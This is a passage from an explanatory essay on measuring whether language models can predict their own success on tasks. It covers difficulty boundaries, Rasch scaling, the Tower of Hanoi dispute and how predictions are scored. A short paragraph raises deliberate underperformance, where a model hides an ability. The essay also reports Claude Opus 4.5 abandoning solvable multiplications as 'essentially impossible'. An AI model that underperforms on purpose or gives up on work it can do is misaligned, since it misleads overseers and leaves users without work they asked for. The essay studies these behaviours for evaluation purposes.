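The 27 successes at five digits could also mean either that every problem has a 67.5% chance of success, or that the model reliably solves 27 of the problems and reliably fails the other 13, perhaps because those involve more carries. A model with perfect self-knowledge would predict 0.675 for every problem in the first case. In the second, it would predict 1 for the problems it solves and 0 for the rest. Several attempts at each problem would distinguish the two cases. They don't replace new problems, though, because ten attempts at each of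 four problems reveal little about five-digit multiplication beyond those four.

### Why the boundary is a band

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers an explanation of the gradual fall. Language models use attention to pick out the relevant parts of a text at each step. On this account, attention to the right digits always comes with a little noise from the wrong ones. The noise adds up as the task gets longer, and the model writes a wrong digit once the total crosses a threshold. The total varies from problem to problem, so at a given length the model gets only some problems wrong.

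Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other counts the directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task. Under this formula, a model that solves half of the problems at length 10 solves 94% at length 5 and 16% at length 20. Accuracy stays close to 1 for short tasks and then declines over a wide range of lengths.

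Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including multiplication, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They usually took 200 samples at each length, for a total of about 200,000 prompts. The curves fitted well in almost every case. This is good evidence that accuracy declines smoothly, but weaker evidence for the mechanism, because a different assumption about how errors accumulate fitted about as well. The boundary for a given task also differed between models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was markedly more accurate than the other two.

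Ordinary addition was the exception, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rising and falling erratically as the numbers got longer, possibly because the model used different methods at different lengths. When the prompt told the model to use one method, accuracy changed smoothly with length. A tester should therefore measure accuracy at every difficulty level that the final test will use, because drawing a straight line between the results for three digits and nine could miss a dip at six.

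How steep the decline looks depends on the unit used to measure difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. Suppose a model gets each move right with 99% probability, however long the puzzle. It would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and under 1% of nine-disk puzzles. Plotted against the number of disks, this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

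In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They defined the threshold as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest, and beyond it accuracy often dropped by more than 50%. They hypothesized that accuracy would decline gradually if a model was genuinely reasoning step by step, and collapse abruptly if it was matching patterns. But their own approximation of accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi raises a fixed chance of getting each move right to the power of the number of moves. This produces an abrupt collapse without any change in how the model reasons, so the shape of the curve can't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

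Their definition of the threshold can still be used to test self-prediction. In the invented table, the steepest drop and the 50% point are both between five and six digits. They would be at different levels if accuracy fell from 100% to 60% at one level and then declined slowly, so a tester should choose one definition before looking at the data.

### Problems the model passes half the time

Multiplication comes with a natural scale of difficulty, but most tasks don't. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for human tests, builds a scale from the results. It gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and relates them by

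P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of passing is 50%. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit, called a logit, above difficulty, 88% at two logits, and 95% at three. In the invented table, each digit from the fourth to the seventh adds between 2.0 and 2.4 logits of difficulty.

Items with a pass rate near 50% are the most informative about a model's ability. The information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so about five attempts at the easier item provide as much information as one attempt at the harder one.

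Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use this in a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. One of their four categories is following instructions under constraints. They began with 823 plain requests and 83 constraints that make a request harder, such as a length limit. They used a fixed template to combine requests with constraints into candidate items, and nine reference models attempted each item 40 times. They kept the 183 items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and fitted the Rasch model to the pass counts.

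To place a new model on this scale, the method repeatedly picks the most informative item given the results so far, then updates its estimate of the model's ability. If the estimate lies outside the range of the nine reference models, a search creates new items. It tries a request with a given number of constraints, measures the pass rate, and scores the item as 1 − 2 × |pass rate − 0.5|. The score is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and falls to 0 at 0% or 100%. The search shifts towards more constraints after easy items and fewer after hard ones.

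Wang and colleagues ran the search on each of the nine reference models, and it mostly worked as intended. Stronger models received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items. On the fitted scale, the models' average chance of passing ranged from 35% to 56%.

The fit was much worse for individual items. Depending on the model, the Rasch predictions typically missed the measured pass rates by 16 to 29 percentage points, whereas chance variation over 40 attempts is only about 8 points for an item with a 50% pass rate. Most of the error therefore comes from the Rasch model, which gives each item a single difficulty for all test-takers. Rasch difficulties are useful for choosing items, but they are poor estimates of a particular model's pass rate on each one.

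The scale also covers a limited range of ability. The reference models have between 4 and 72 billion parameters. One of the five new models, a small reasoning model called Falcon-H1R-7B, was already above all the reference models on the scale. Its estimated ability rose from 1.38 to 1.76 logits after the search added 49 usable items. The strongest commercial models would probably need new items too.

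Testers can locate the boundary efficiently with problems that the model solves about 50% of the time. To test self-prediction, the held-out set also needs problems that the model nearly always solves and problems that it nearly always fails, so that testers can check whether the model's predictions tell them apart.

### Levels chosen for each model

Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, used a simpler method. They asked five models whether satisfiability problems had solutions, then selected, for each model, the difficulty levels with pass rates between 0.30 and 0.90. They wanted plenty of both right and wrong answers at these levels so that they could compare the written reasoning behind them.

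The selected levels differed widely between models, and no single level would have suited all five. Qwen3-14B scored above the 0.30–0.90 band at every level tested. Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B dropped below 0.30 on harder levels, while Llama3-70B stayed within the band from the second level to the fifth. Sourav and Balwani call the band an "ad hoc rule", and its cutoffs have no special significance. The band is meant to ensure enough successes and failures for a comparison, which a test of self-prediction also needs.

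The researchers used a solver to establish whether each problem had a solution. A model that answered "satisfiable" got credit only if it supplied values that met every condition. Answers that were cut off, stuck in a loop or unreadable went into separate categories and didn't count as wrong reasoning. The researchers also tuned a program on half of the problems to detect failing attempts from the written reasoning, then evaluated it on the other half.

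One level can also mix two kinds of problem with very different pass rates. Within its selected levels, Llama3-70B got 52.6% of the satisfiable problems right but only 15.9% of the unsatisfiable ones, because it usually claimed that an unsatisfiable problem had a solution. An equal mix would give a pass rate of about 34%, which isn't accurate for either kind. A tester who generates both kinds should measure a separate boundary for each.

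### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A pass rate can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability, and the tester then finds a false boundary. This possibility was central to a public argument in 2025 over a paper from Apple.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size: solving the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting a group of people across a river. They analysed 25 samples per model at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of output. Accuracy declined with size and then fell to nearly zero, at a point that differed between models. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and at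 about the same point when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments had caused the collapse. He first objected that the full solution for 13 disks was longer than the models could write. At about ten tokens per move, it takes about 82,000 tokens, compared with 41,000 for 12 disks. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

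His second objection was that some of the river crossings were impossible. In this puzzle, each actor has an agent, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present. For four or more pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people. With six or more pairs, no solution exists, so every model scored zero at those sizes regardless of its ability.

Claude Opus did most of the writing of the reply, and The Decoder, a news site, reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it contained many errors. In a later version, Lawsen corrected the token calculation, acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the output limit, and suggested that they had chosen to stop early. The objection about river crossings doesn't depend on any of this. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025)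 cites the general rule that a boat for three can take at most five pairs across, while a boat for four can take any number.

Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper, removing the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They defended the remaining puzzles by looking at where the first wrong move occurred. The eight-disk puzzle needs 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first illegal move typically came around move 40. This is strong evidence against the idea that models merely ran out of space or stopped to save it, because cutting a list short doesn't introduce illegal moves. They also pointed out that most models already failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

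Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each configuration ten times. To get around output limits in the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and restarted from the resulting position. The model still struggled at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved pieces back and forth indefinitely. Output length therefore can't fully explain the collapse, and a more complex set-up can make performance worse.

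The results on river crossings changed a lot once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves are safe. The number of pairs is therefore a bad measure of difficulty, since a puzzle with twenty times as many pairs can be easier. Ten runs are few, and even ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance.

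Later researchers avoided these problems. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi because it can be solved at every size. Raju and Netrapalli varied the number of moves they asked for but always used ten disks. They also labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help, and included in the prompt a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still declined as they asked for more moves, and the decline fitted their formula for accumulating errors. They take this as evidence that small errors, rather than a breakdown of reasoning, cause the collapse.

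Testers of self-prediction don't need to settle that disagreement about why models fail. They only need a decline that is real and repeatable under stated conditions. The Tower of Hanoi result for 2025 models meets this standard, at least when a model has to write out the moves itself. The river crossings with six or more pairs do not meet it, because they are impossible for every model.

As puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly recognised that the task was beyond them, but the reduced effort may itself have caused the failures. They also caution that in their own stepwise runs, a mistake ended the attempt and so reduced the total amount of text. Asking a model to predict its success before each attempt avoids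 this ambiguity.

### Other sources of false boundaries

**Prompts.** Sourav and Balwani reran unsatisfiable problems with a prompt that told Llama3-70B to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions. Its accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. This gain may not reflect better reasoning, because the researchers graded only the answers to these problems, and a prompt that merely made the model answer "unsatisfiable" more often would also raise the score. A tester should try such a prompt on satisfiable problems as well. Multiplication gives clearer evidence. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, and it then outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given an ordinary prompt.

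Some models don't attempt problems they can solve. In the forum test, Claude Opus 4.5 at first abandoned the longer multiplications as "essentially impossible" and got 4 of 12 right. It got all 12 right when the prompt required it to attempt every problem, work each one out by two methods and resolve any differences. Results from the first prompt would have put the boundary at around seven digits, but the model could manage at least fourteen.

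Sampling settings also affect where a model starts to fail. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks in the stacking puzzle when they turned off randomness, but only at 30 blocks when they left it on. A tester should therefore look for a reasonably good prompt and suitable settings before measuring, then keep both unchanged.

**Output limits and unreadable answers.** An answer cut off by the output limit counts as a failure if the model is predicting whether it will finish within that limit, but if it is predicting whether it can do the calculation at all, the tester needs a higher limit. Discarding truncated answers is risky because longer problems produce more of them, so the attempts that remain may be the easier ones. Shojaee and colleagues kept only samples in the requested format, which could have this effect.

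An answer key with more errors on harder tasks can make a model appear to start failing on tasks it gets right. For example, many programs store large numbers in a format that is exact only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. The product of two nine-digit numbers is larger than that, so the program may round off its last digits. A model that multiplied perfectly would then appear to fail from about nine digits on. Computing the key with exact integer arithmetic prevents this.

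The instructions can also differ from what the checker tests. Lawsen noticed that the block-stacking prompt told the models to find the shortest possible solution, while the checker accepted any valid one. The models may have been attempting a much harder task than the one the researchers scored.

The tester can screen out problems that have no solution by generating each problem from a known solution, running a solver, or applying a mathematical test. For instance, Utsho and colleagues include a puzzle about measuring out an exact amount of water with two jugs. It can be solved only if the target is no larger than the bigger jug and is a multiple of the largest number that divides both capacities. Jugs of 4 and 6 litres cannot measure 5 litres, because 5 is not a multiple of 2.

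Shojaee and colleagues turned tools off because they wanted to study the models' own reasoning, and a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is easy to find. The Decoder reported an objection from Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI systems, that people use language models together with such tools. Both set-ups are legitimate, but a model may start to fail at a different difficulty in each, so it has to be told which one its predictions are about. The tester also needs to know whether the model used tools. In the forum test, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes gave correct long products without showing any work, and the author couldn't tell whether they had run code.

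Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how far the set-up can move the point at which a model starts to fail. They completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using small, non-reasoning models. Their system asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh request that contained only the current position and the information needed for that step. It discarded suspicious answers, such as malformed ones, and kept sampling until one move led every other by a set number of votes.

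The arithmetic explains why this works. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes selects the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, voting picks the wrong move about once in 100 million moves, which gives a 99% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Without voting, a 1% error rate per move would usually cause a mistake within a few hundred moves. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the method needs someone to divide the task into steps beforehand. A system built from weaker models can thus solve a puzzle with 20 disks, even though a strong model working alone can fail with eight.

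**Deliberate underperformance.** A model may also fail on purpose, for example because it was rewarded in training for hiding an ability or was instructed to hide it. Its measured boundary would then be lower than its real one.

Any of these conditions can change when a developer updates a model, and the model itself may improve. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed on its block-stacking tasks, a type of puzzle on which the accuracy of the models in the Apple study had collapsed. A tester who compares a new model's predictions with the point where an old model started to fail could mistake accurate confidence for overconfidence. The attempts and the predictions have to come from the same version of the model, under the same conditions.

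## Asking the model for its prediction before it solves the task

After the tester freezes the boundary, the model has to predict whether it will succeed on each held-out item before attempting it. The wording of the request can change the reply without changing the model's ability. When Qian and colleagues told models to answer as if on a past date, most of the models' claims to already know the facts disappeared, but their accuracy stayed the same. The tester therefore has to choose the form of the question carefully, and also has to stop the model from solving the problem before it predicts.

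### Five forms of question

| Question | What the reply can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "How likely are you to solve this problem, from 0% to 100%?" | Overconfidence and AUROC | Whether the model would act on the number |
| "Will you solve this problem, yes or no?" | Whether a yes goes with success | How sure the model is, and where it draws the line |
| "What percentage of six-digit multiplications would you get right?" | Where the model places its own boundary | Whether it can tell the easier six-digit problems from the harder ones |
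| "Answer this question or pass it to your partner." | Whether the choice follows the model's own success | How much of the choice is a general reluctance to pass |
| "Will you take this job, for $1 if you succeed and a $1 penalty if you fail?" | Whether the model's decisions earn a profit | Whether a refusal comes from doubt or from caution about losses |

A yes-or-no reply still yields an AUROC, since ties count as half. If a model answers yes before 90% of its successes and 60% of its failures, its AUROC is (1 + 0.9 − 0.6) / 2, or 0.65. Overconfidence is harder to measure from these replies, because a yes could mean a 55% or a 99% chance of success. Asking whether the chance is above a stated figure helps.

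If a contract earns the model R for success and loses it L for failure, accepting is profitable on average when the chance of success is above L / (R + L). This threshold is 50% when the two amounts are equal and 75% when the penalty is three times the reward. A tester could offer the same job at several penalties to narrow down the probability the model acts on, without asking for a number. Letting the model hand questions to a partner sets a similar threshold. If the partner gets 60% of questions right, the team does best when the model hands over every question where its own chance is below 60%.

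An advantage of asking about a whole class of tasks is that the model has nothing to solve. But the model may answer from what it has read about language models in general. The tester also has to say exactly what the percentage refers to, which was unclear in the forum test of Claude Opus 4.5.

### Inline solving

Suppose a tester asks a reasoning model how likely it is to multiply 6,204 by 8,713 correctly. The model can do the multiplication in its reasoning, check the product, and then reply 97%. This is inline solving, where a model works a problem out when asked only to predict whether it will succeed. The reply may be accurate, but it is a judgement about an answer the model already has, and the tester would mistake it for a prediction made before solving. It would also be of little use to an agent deciding whether to start a task, because making the forecast takes as much work as doing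 the task.

Telling a reasoning model not to solve the problem and to give only a numerical prediction is not enough, because it can write thousands of tokens of working before its visible reply. Some developers let users cap this working with a reasoning budget, and a budget of zero removes it. The model can still do a little calculation, because it processes the whole question before it produces the first token. For 34 × 7, that may be enough to find the product.

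A budget of zero also changes what the tester measures, because the attempts have to use the same setting. The predictions and the boundary then both describe a weaker version of the model than the one people normally use. Tasks that require the model to act avoid this problem. To fix a fault in a large program, for example, the model has to open files and run commands, so its written reasoning beforehand can contain a plan but not a tested solution. If the model's weights are public, a tester can also read the prediction from its internal activity before it writes any reasoning or answer, as Yax and colleagues did.

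Testers can also check for inline solving afterwards. If the developer discloses the model's working, testers can search it for the answer or for intermediate steps. If not, they can compare the number of tokens the model used to predict with the number it used to solve. A prediction that takes 3,000 tokens is suspicious if the solution takes 3,500. A study of 20 models has detected inline solving.

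### Predictions on 1,140 coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, published in December 2025, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks in a single attempt. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests. The researchers told the models not to solve the problem and to reply only with a percentage, and warned that predicting success and then failing would lead to "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks separately. In the first two of the paper's three experiments, the researchers set the reasoning budget to zero.

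Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance, so their errors were more in their overall confidence than in which tasks they thought were harder. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend towards better predictions as their models became more capable. In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs, although most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

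The warning probably pushed the percentages down, so a neutral prompt might have produced even more overconfidence. Stated probabilities generally depend on the wording of the prompt. A tester comparing confidence between models therefore has to use the same wording for all of them, and even then the result holds only for that wording.

### Contracts with a penalty

The second experiment added payoffs and feedback. A model received nine job offers one after another, each for a single BigCodeBench task. It stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted job earned $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't. The model then saw the outcome and its running total, and it could still see all the earlier offers.

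Barkan and colleagues collected 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine offers, each either solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns. The researchers used each pattern once and filled it with randomly chosen tasks, with some substitutions for two models released later. A model that accepted every offer would therefore break even, as would one that declined every offer. A run of failures did not make the next task more or less likely to be solvable. A model that predicted perfectly would have earned an average of $0.50 per offer.

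GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate with experience and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at ranking tasks, but it made better use of its existing ability by declining more offers. For example, a model that accepts half of the offers and succeeds at 70% of those earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20 per offer. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also increased their profits greatly. No model lowered its average prediction to the true success rate of 50%.

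The researchers also checked whether the models' decisions agreed with their stated probabilities. For each model and each running total, they found the probability cutoff that best separated accepted offers from declined ones, and nearly all decisions were consistent with it. The cutoffs were above the break-even point of 50%, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. A model with a cutoff of 75% treats losing a dollar as three times as bad as winning one is good. They conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions based on estimates that were too high.

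Two features of the design make that conclusion less certain. The model wrote its percentage immediately before its decision, in the same reply, so it may simply have matched the decision to that number. The prompt also included an instruction to treat a failed job as a sign of overconfidence and to be "more judicious in the future", which could produce a high cutoff whatever the model's attitude to risk.

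The contracts used only tasks that all of the original models could solve or that none could, leaving out the 676 that only some had solved. A model could therefore make money by recognising tasks that are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own particular strengths.

### Predictions during long tasks

For the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported fault in a real software project. They tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 of the tasks, allowing up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated the chance that it would eventually succeed. Reasoning models were allowed to use their hidden reasoning here, because they couldn't complete the task by reasoning alone.

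The final estimate, given after the work was submitted, separated successes from failures significantly better than the first one in only four of the ten models. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as a model gained information about a task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would eventually solve. It later fell below its starting value as their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they would fail too. GPT-4o was the only model to become substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

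Only the earliest of these estimates are close to advance predictions, and even the first came after one tool call. The later ones also reflect the model's judgement of its work so far. The result is still important for someone supervising an agent, because an estimate that keeps rising on a failing task gives no signal to stop.

### Passing questions to a teammate

Ackerman avoided using numbers stated by the model, reasoning that a language model can produce a convincing self-description from the texts it has read. In his Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions with no option to pass. It later gets the same questions in a game, where it can answer each one or leave it to a teammate. The aim is for the two to get as many right as possible. Before the game, the model reads the record of an earlier round with different questions, which shows how often the teammate was right.

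Ackerman tested the 17 models on four question sets. He took one set of multiple-choice science questions and one of short-answer factual questions, then converted each into the other format. This let him separate the effects of subject and format, neither of which was significant. Few models showed a clear link, on all four sets, between having answered a question correctly earlier and choosing to answer it. No correlation exceeded 0.3 after he adjusted for surface features. Newer models tended to do better.

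The figure of 0.3 may understate how well the models can judge their own chances. Correctness is a crude measure of what a model knew, because guessing gets about one four-option question in four right. For models whose probabilities for each option were available, Ackerman measured uncertainty by how evenly those probabilities were spread. The correlation between this measure and the choice to answer or pass reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models, GPT-5 most of all, were also very reluctant to pass, even to a teammate with a perfect record. If a model almost never passes, its choices reveal little about how well it can judge its chances.

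A sceptic could explain the 0.5 as Crystal and Foote explained the dolphin's skips, by saying that the model passes by default when no answer is strong. The game also isn't strictly a test of advance prediction, because a model that doesn't pass answers immediately and may have settled on its answer before deciding whether to pass.

### Ratings of effort and ability

Confidence may be the wrong thing to ask about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, from chess puzzles to moral judgements, and had them rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven scales. The scales were confidence, effort, understanding, ability and three that were more emotional, such as pleasantness. The researchers treated a high effort rating as a sign of failure.

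For most models, effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On average, the best scale for each model had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Part of this margin is an artefact of choosing the best of several scales after seeing the results. Effort was usually the best predictor on reasoning problems, while ability and confidence were better predictors on factual recall, where success has little to do with how hard the model tries.

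Effort ratings still predicted failure after the researchers adjusted for question and response length. Larger models also gave lower effort ratings on the same tasks, which suggests the ratings depend on the model as well as the question.

The models gave all these ratings after answering. In a smaller experiment on the hard tasks, six models reflected on their confidence, effort or ability before deciding whether to answer or abstain. The table gives their accuracy on the questions they answered.

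| Model | Had to answer everything | Reflected on confidence | Reflected on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 45.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

Asking about effort worked clearly better than asking about confidence for Claude and slightly better for DeepSeek. It made almost no difference for the other models, though Llama did slightly worse. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of failures that the abstentions caught. A model can raise this score by abstaining too often. Claude scored 0.59 after reflecting on effort, but since it failed 72% of these questions, it could have scored 0.84 by abstaining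 from all of them.

Thinking about how much work a problem needs may also lead the model to start solving it before it gives its rating. The tester can use effort ratings to rank problems, but a rating of 7 isn't a probability. To measure overconfidence, the tester must first work out, on other problems, how often the model succeeds when it gives a 7.

### Models that always give the same reply

None of these methods works if a model gives the same reply to everything. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 models on 524 items and found that several came close to doing this. The battery covers six areas, including attention and social reasoning. In five of them, he asks the model for an answer first, then asks whether it would keep or withdraw that answer and whether it would bet on it. The score is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right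 ones. A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 percentage points, while a model that gives the same reply to everything scores about zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39.4 points, and seven other models reached at least 15. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although it scored 100% for accuracy in four of the five areas.

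In the sixth area, the model chooses how to respond before answering. It can answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn at most half credit, or decline and earn a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as a sign that it monitors its answers but doesn't adjust its behaviour beforehand. The payoffs suggest a more favourable explanation, because a model with a better than even chance of being right should always answer directly. The items can be easy, and one sample asks for the chemical formula of water. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering nearly everything directly was close to the best policy.

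A follow-up paper, Cacioli's *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), introduces a check that screens out fixed policies. The idea comes from clinical personality questionnaires, where psychologists look for distorted patterns of response before they interpret the results. The check uses six indices, and a model fails if it does any of the following:

- keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers
- withdraws at least half of its right answers
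- withdraws at least half of its answers on items where 85% or more of the models keep theirs
- withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones.

DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B failed, and two more models received a warning. On 37% of the items it got right, DeepSeek-R1 both withdrew its answer and bet that the answer was correct. The withdrawals may have come from a habit of caution that had little to do with doubt.

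The check catches extreme policies but lets other uninformative ones through. When Cacioli tried it on simulated data, a policy of keeping a random 80% of answers passed, though random choices reveal nothing about correctness. Of the five models that kept nearly every answer, three also passed. The evidence for the check is also partly circular. Among models that passed, keeping an answer correlated with its being right at 0.18 on average, while among models that failed there was no positive correlation. But a model can fail for withdrawing right answers more often than wrong ones, so some difference between the two groups was bound to appear.

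Testers who ask for probabilities need a similar check, because no scoring method can reveal much when a model reports nearly the same confidence on every task, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Oliveira's test.

### Overconfident on tasks, modest in general

Two results from late 2026 seem to conflict. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tested three models with publicly available weights: GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which have 9 billion each. The models were tested on two sets of terminal tasks, which require typing commands to, for example, configure a system or repair a program. Before each task, the model saw only the written instructions and predicted its success as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged five predictions per task and compared the average with the results of repeated attempts, usually 32. All three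 models were overconfident on both sets of tasks.

| Model | Success rate, easier set | Overconfidence, easier set | Success rate, harder set | Overconfidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

On the easier set, these figures imply average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80%. The models' success rates differed by as much as 31 points, but their average predictions differed by only 9. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it. The predictions did reflect difficulty to some extent, since all three models made lower predictions on the harder set. Qwen3.5-9B also predicted only an 18% chance of success on a task that it solved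 once in 32 attempts.

The models had to predict without a description of the software that would run their commands. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on the easier set varied from 25% to 43% depending on that software.

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026) reports quick experiments in which recent frontier models underestimated their capabilities. The models estimated their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much weaker Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. The models barely changed their estimates when they could browse the web and run code to test themselves. Most of the changes came from models finding their training cutoff and inferring that they must be a model released after it. The models knew which family they belonged to, but not their version or size, which developers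 normally give them in standing instructions.

The two results are compatible because both the models and the questions differed. A score on a general index doesn't show which tasks a model will fail. To estimate its score well, a model also has to know the scale and where current models stand on it. A model that mistakenly believes it is an older one will underestimate its score, even if it would judge every individual task correctly.

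Variengien suggests that a model's beliefs about its abilities come mainly from text about earlier models, and very little from the many hard tasks it solved during training. Models would then underestimate abilities that have recently improved. This fits Claude Opus 4.5's low predictions for long multiplication and the finding by Qian and colleagues that most frontier models understate what they know. On terminal tasks, models may instead overestimate themselves, because the instructions describe the goal but not obstacles such as a missing package or an obscure error message.

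Part of the difference may have a simpler cause, which is that models predict about 80% whatever their ability. Such a model would be overconfident by 38 points if it solved 42% of the tasks and underconfident by 15 if it solved 95%. As models improved, they would move from overconfidence to underconfidence without getting better at judging their own ability. GLM-5.2's smaller gap is consistent with this, though three models are too few to establish it. A tester could test this explanation by asking the newest models for both an index score and a probability on each terminal task, and then letting them attempt the tasks.

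## Scoring predictions against measured success

After the model has predicted its success on the held-out items and attempted them, the tester compares the predictions with the results. The tester can use several different scores for this, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

### One data set, different verdicts

The invented model from the earlier example solved every two-digit multiplication problem and almost none with seven digits. Suppose it has the same pass rates on 240 held-out problems, 40 at each length, and predicts the same chance of success for every problem of a given length.

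| Digits in each number | Predicted chance of success | Pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.000 | −0.010 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.000 | −0.030 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.675 | +0.225 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.225 | +0.575 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.025 | +0.625 |
| Average | 0.877 | 0.646 | +0.231 |

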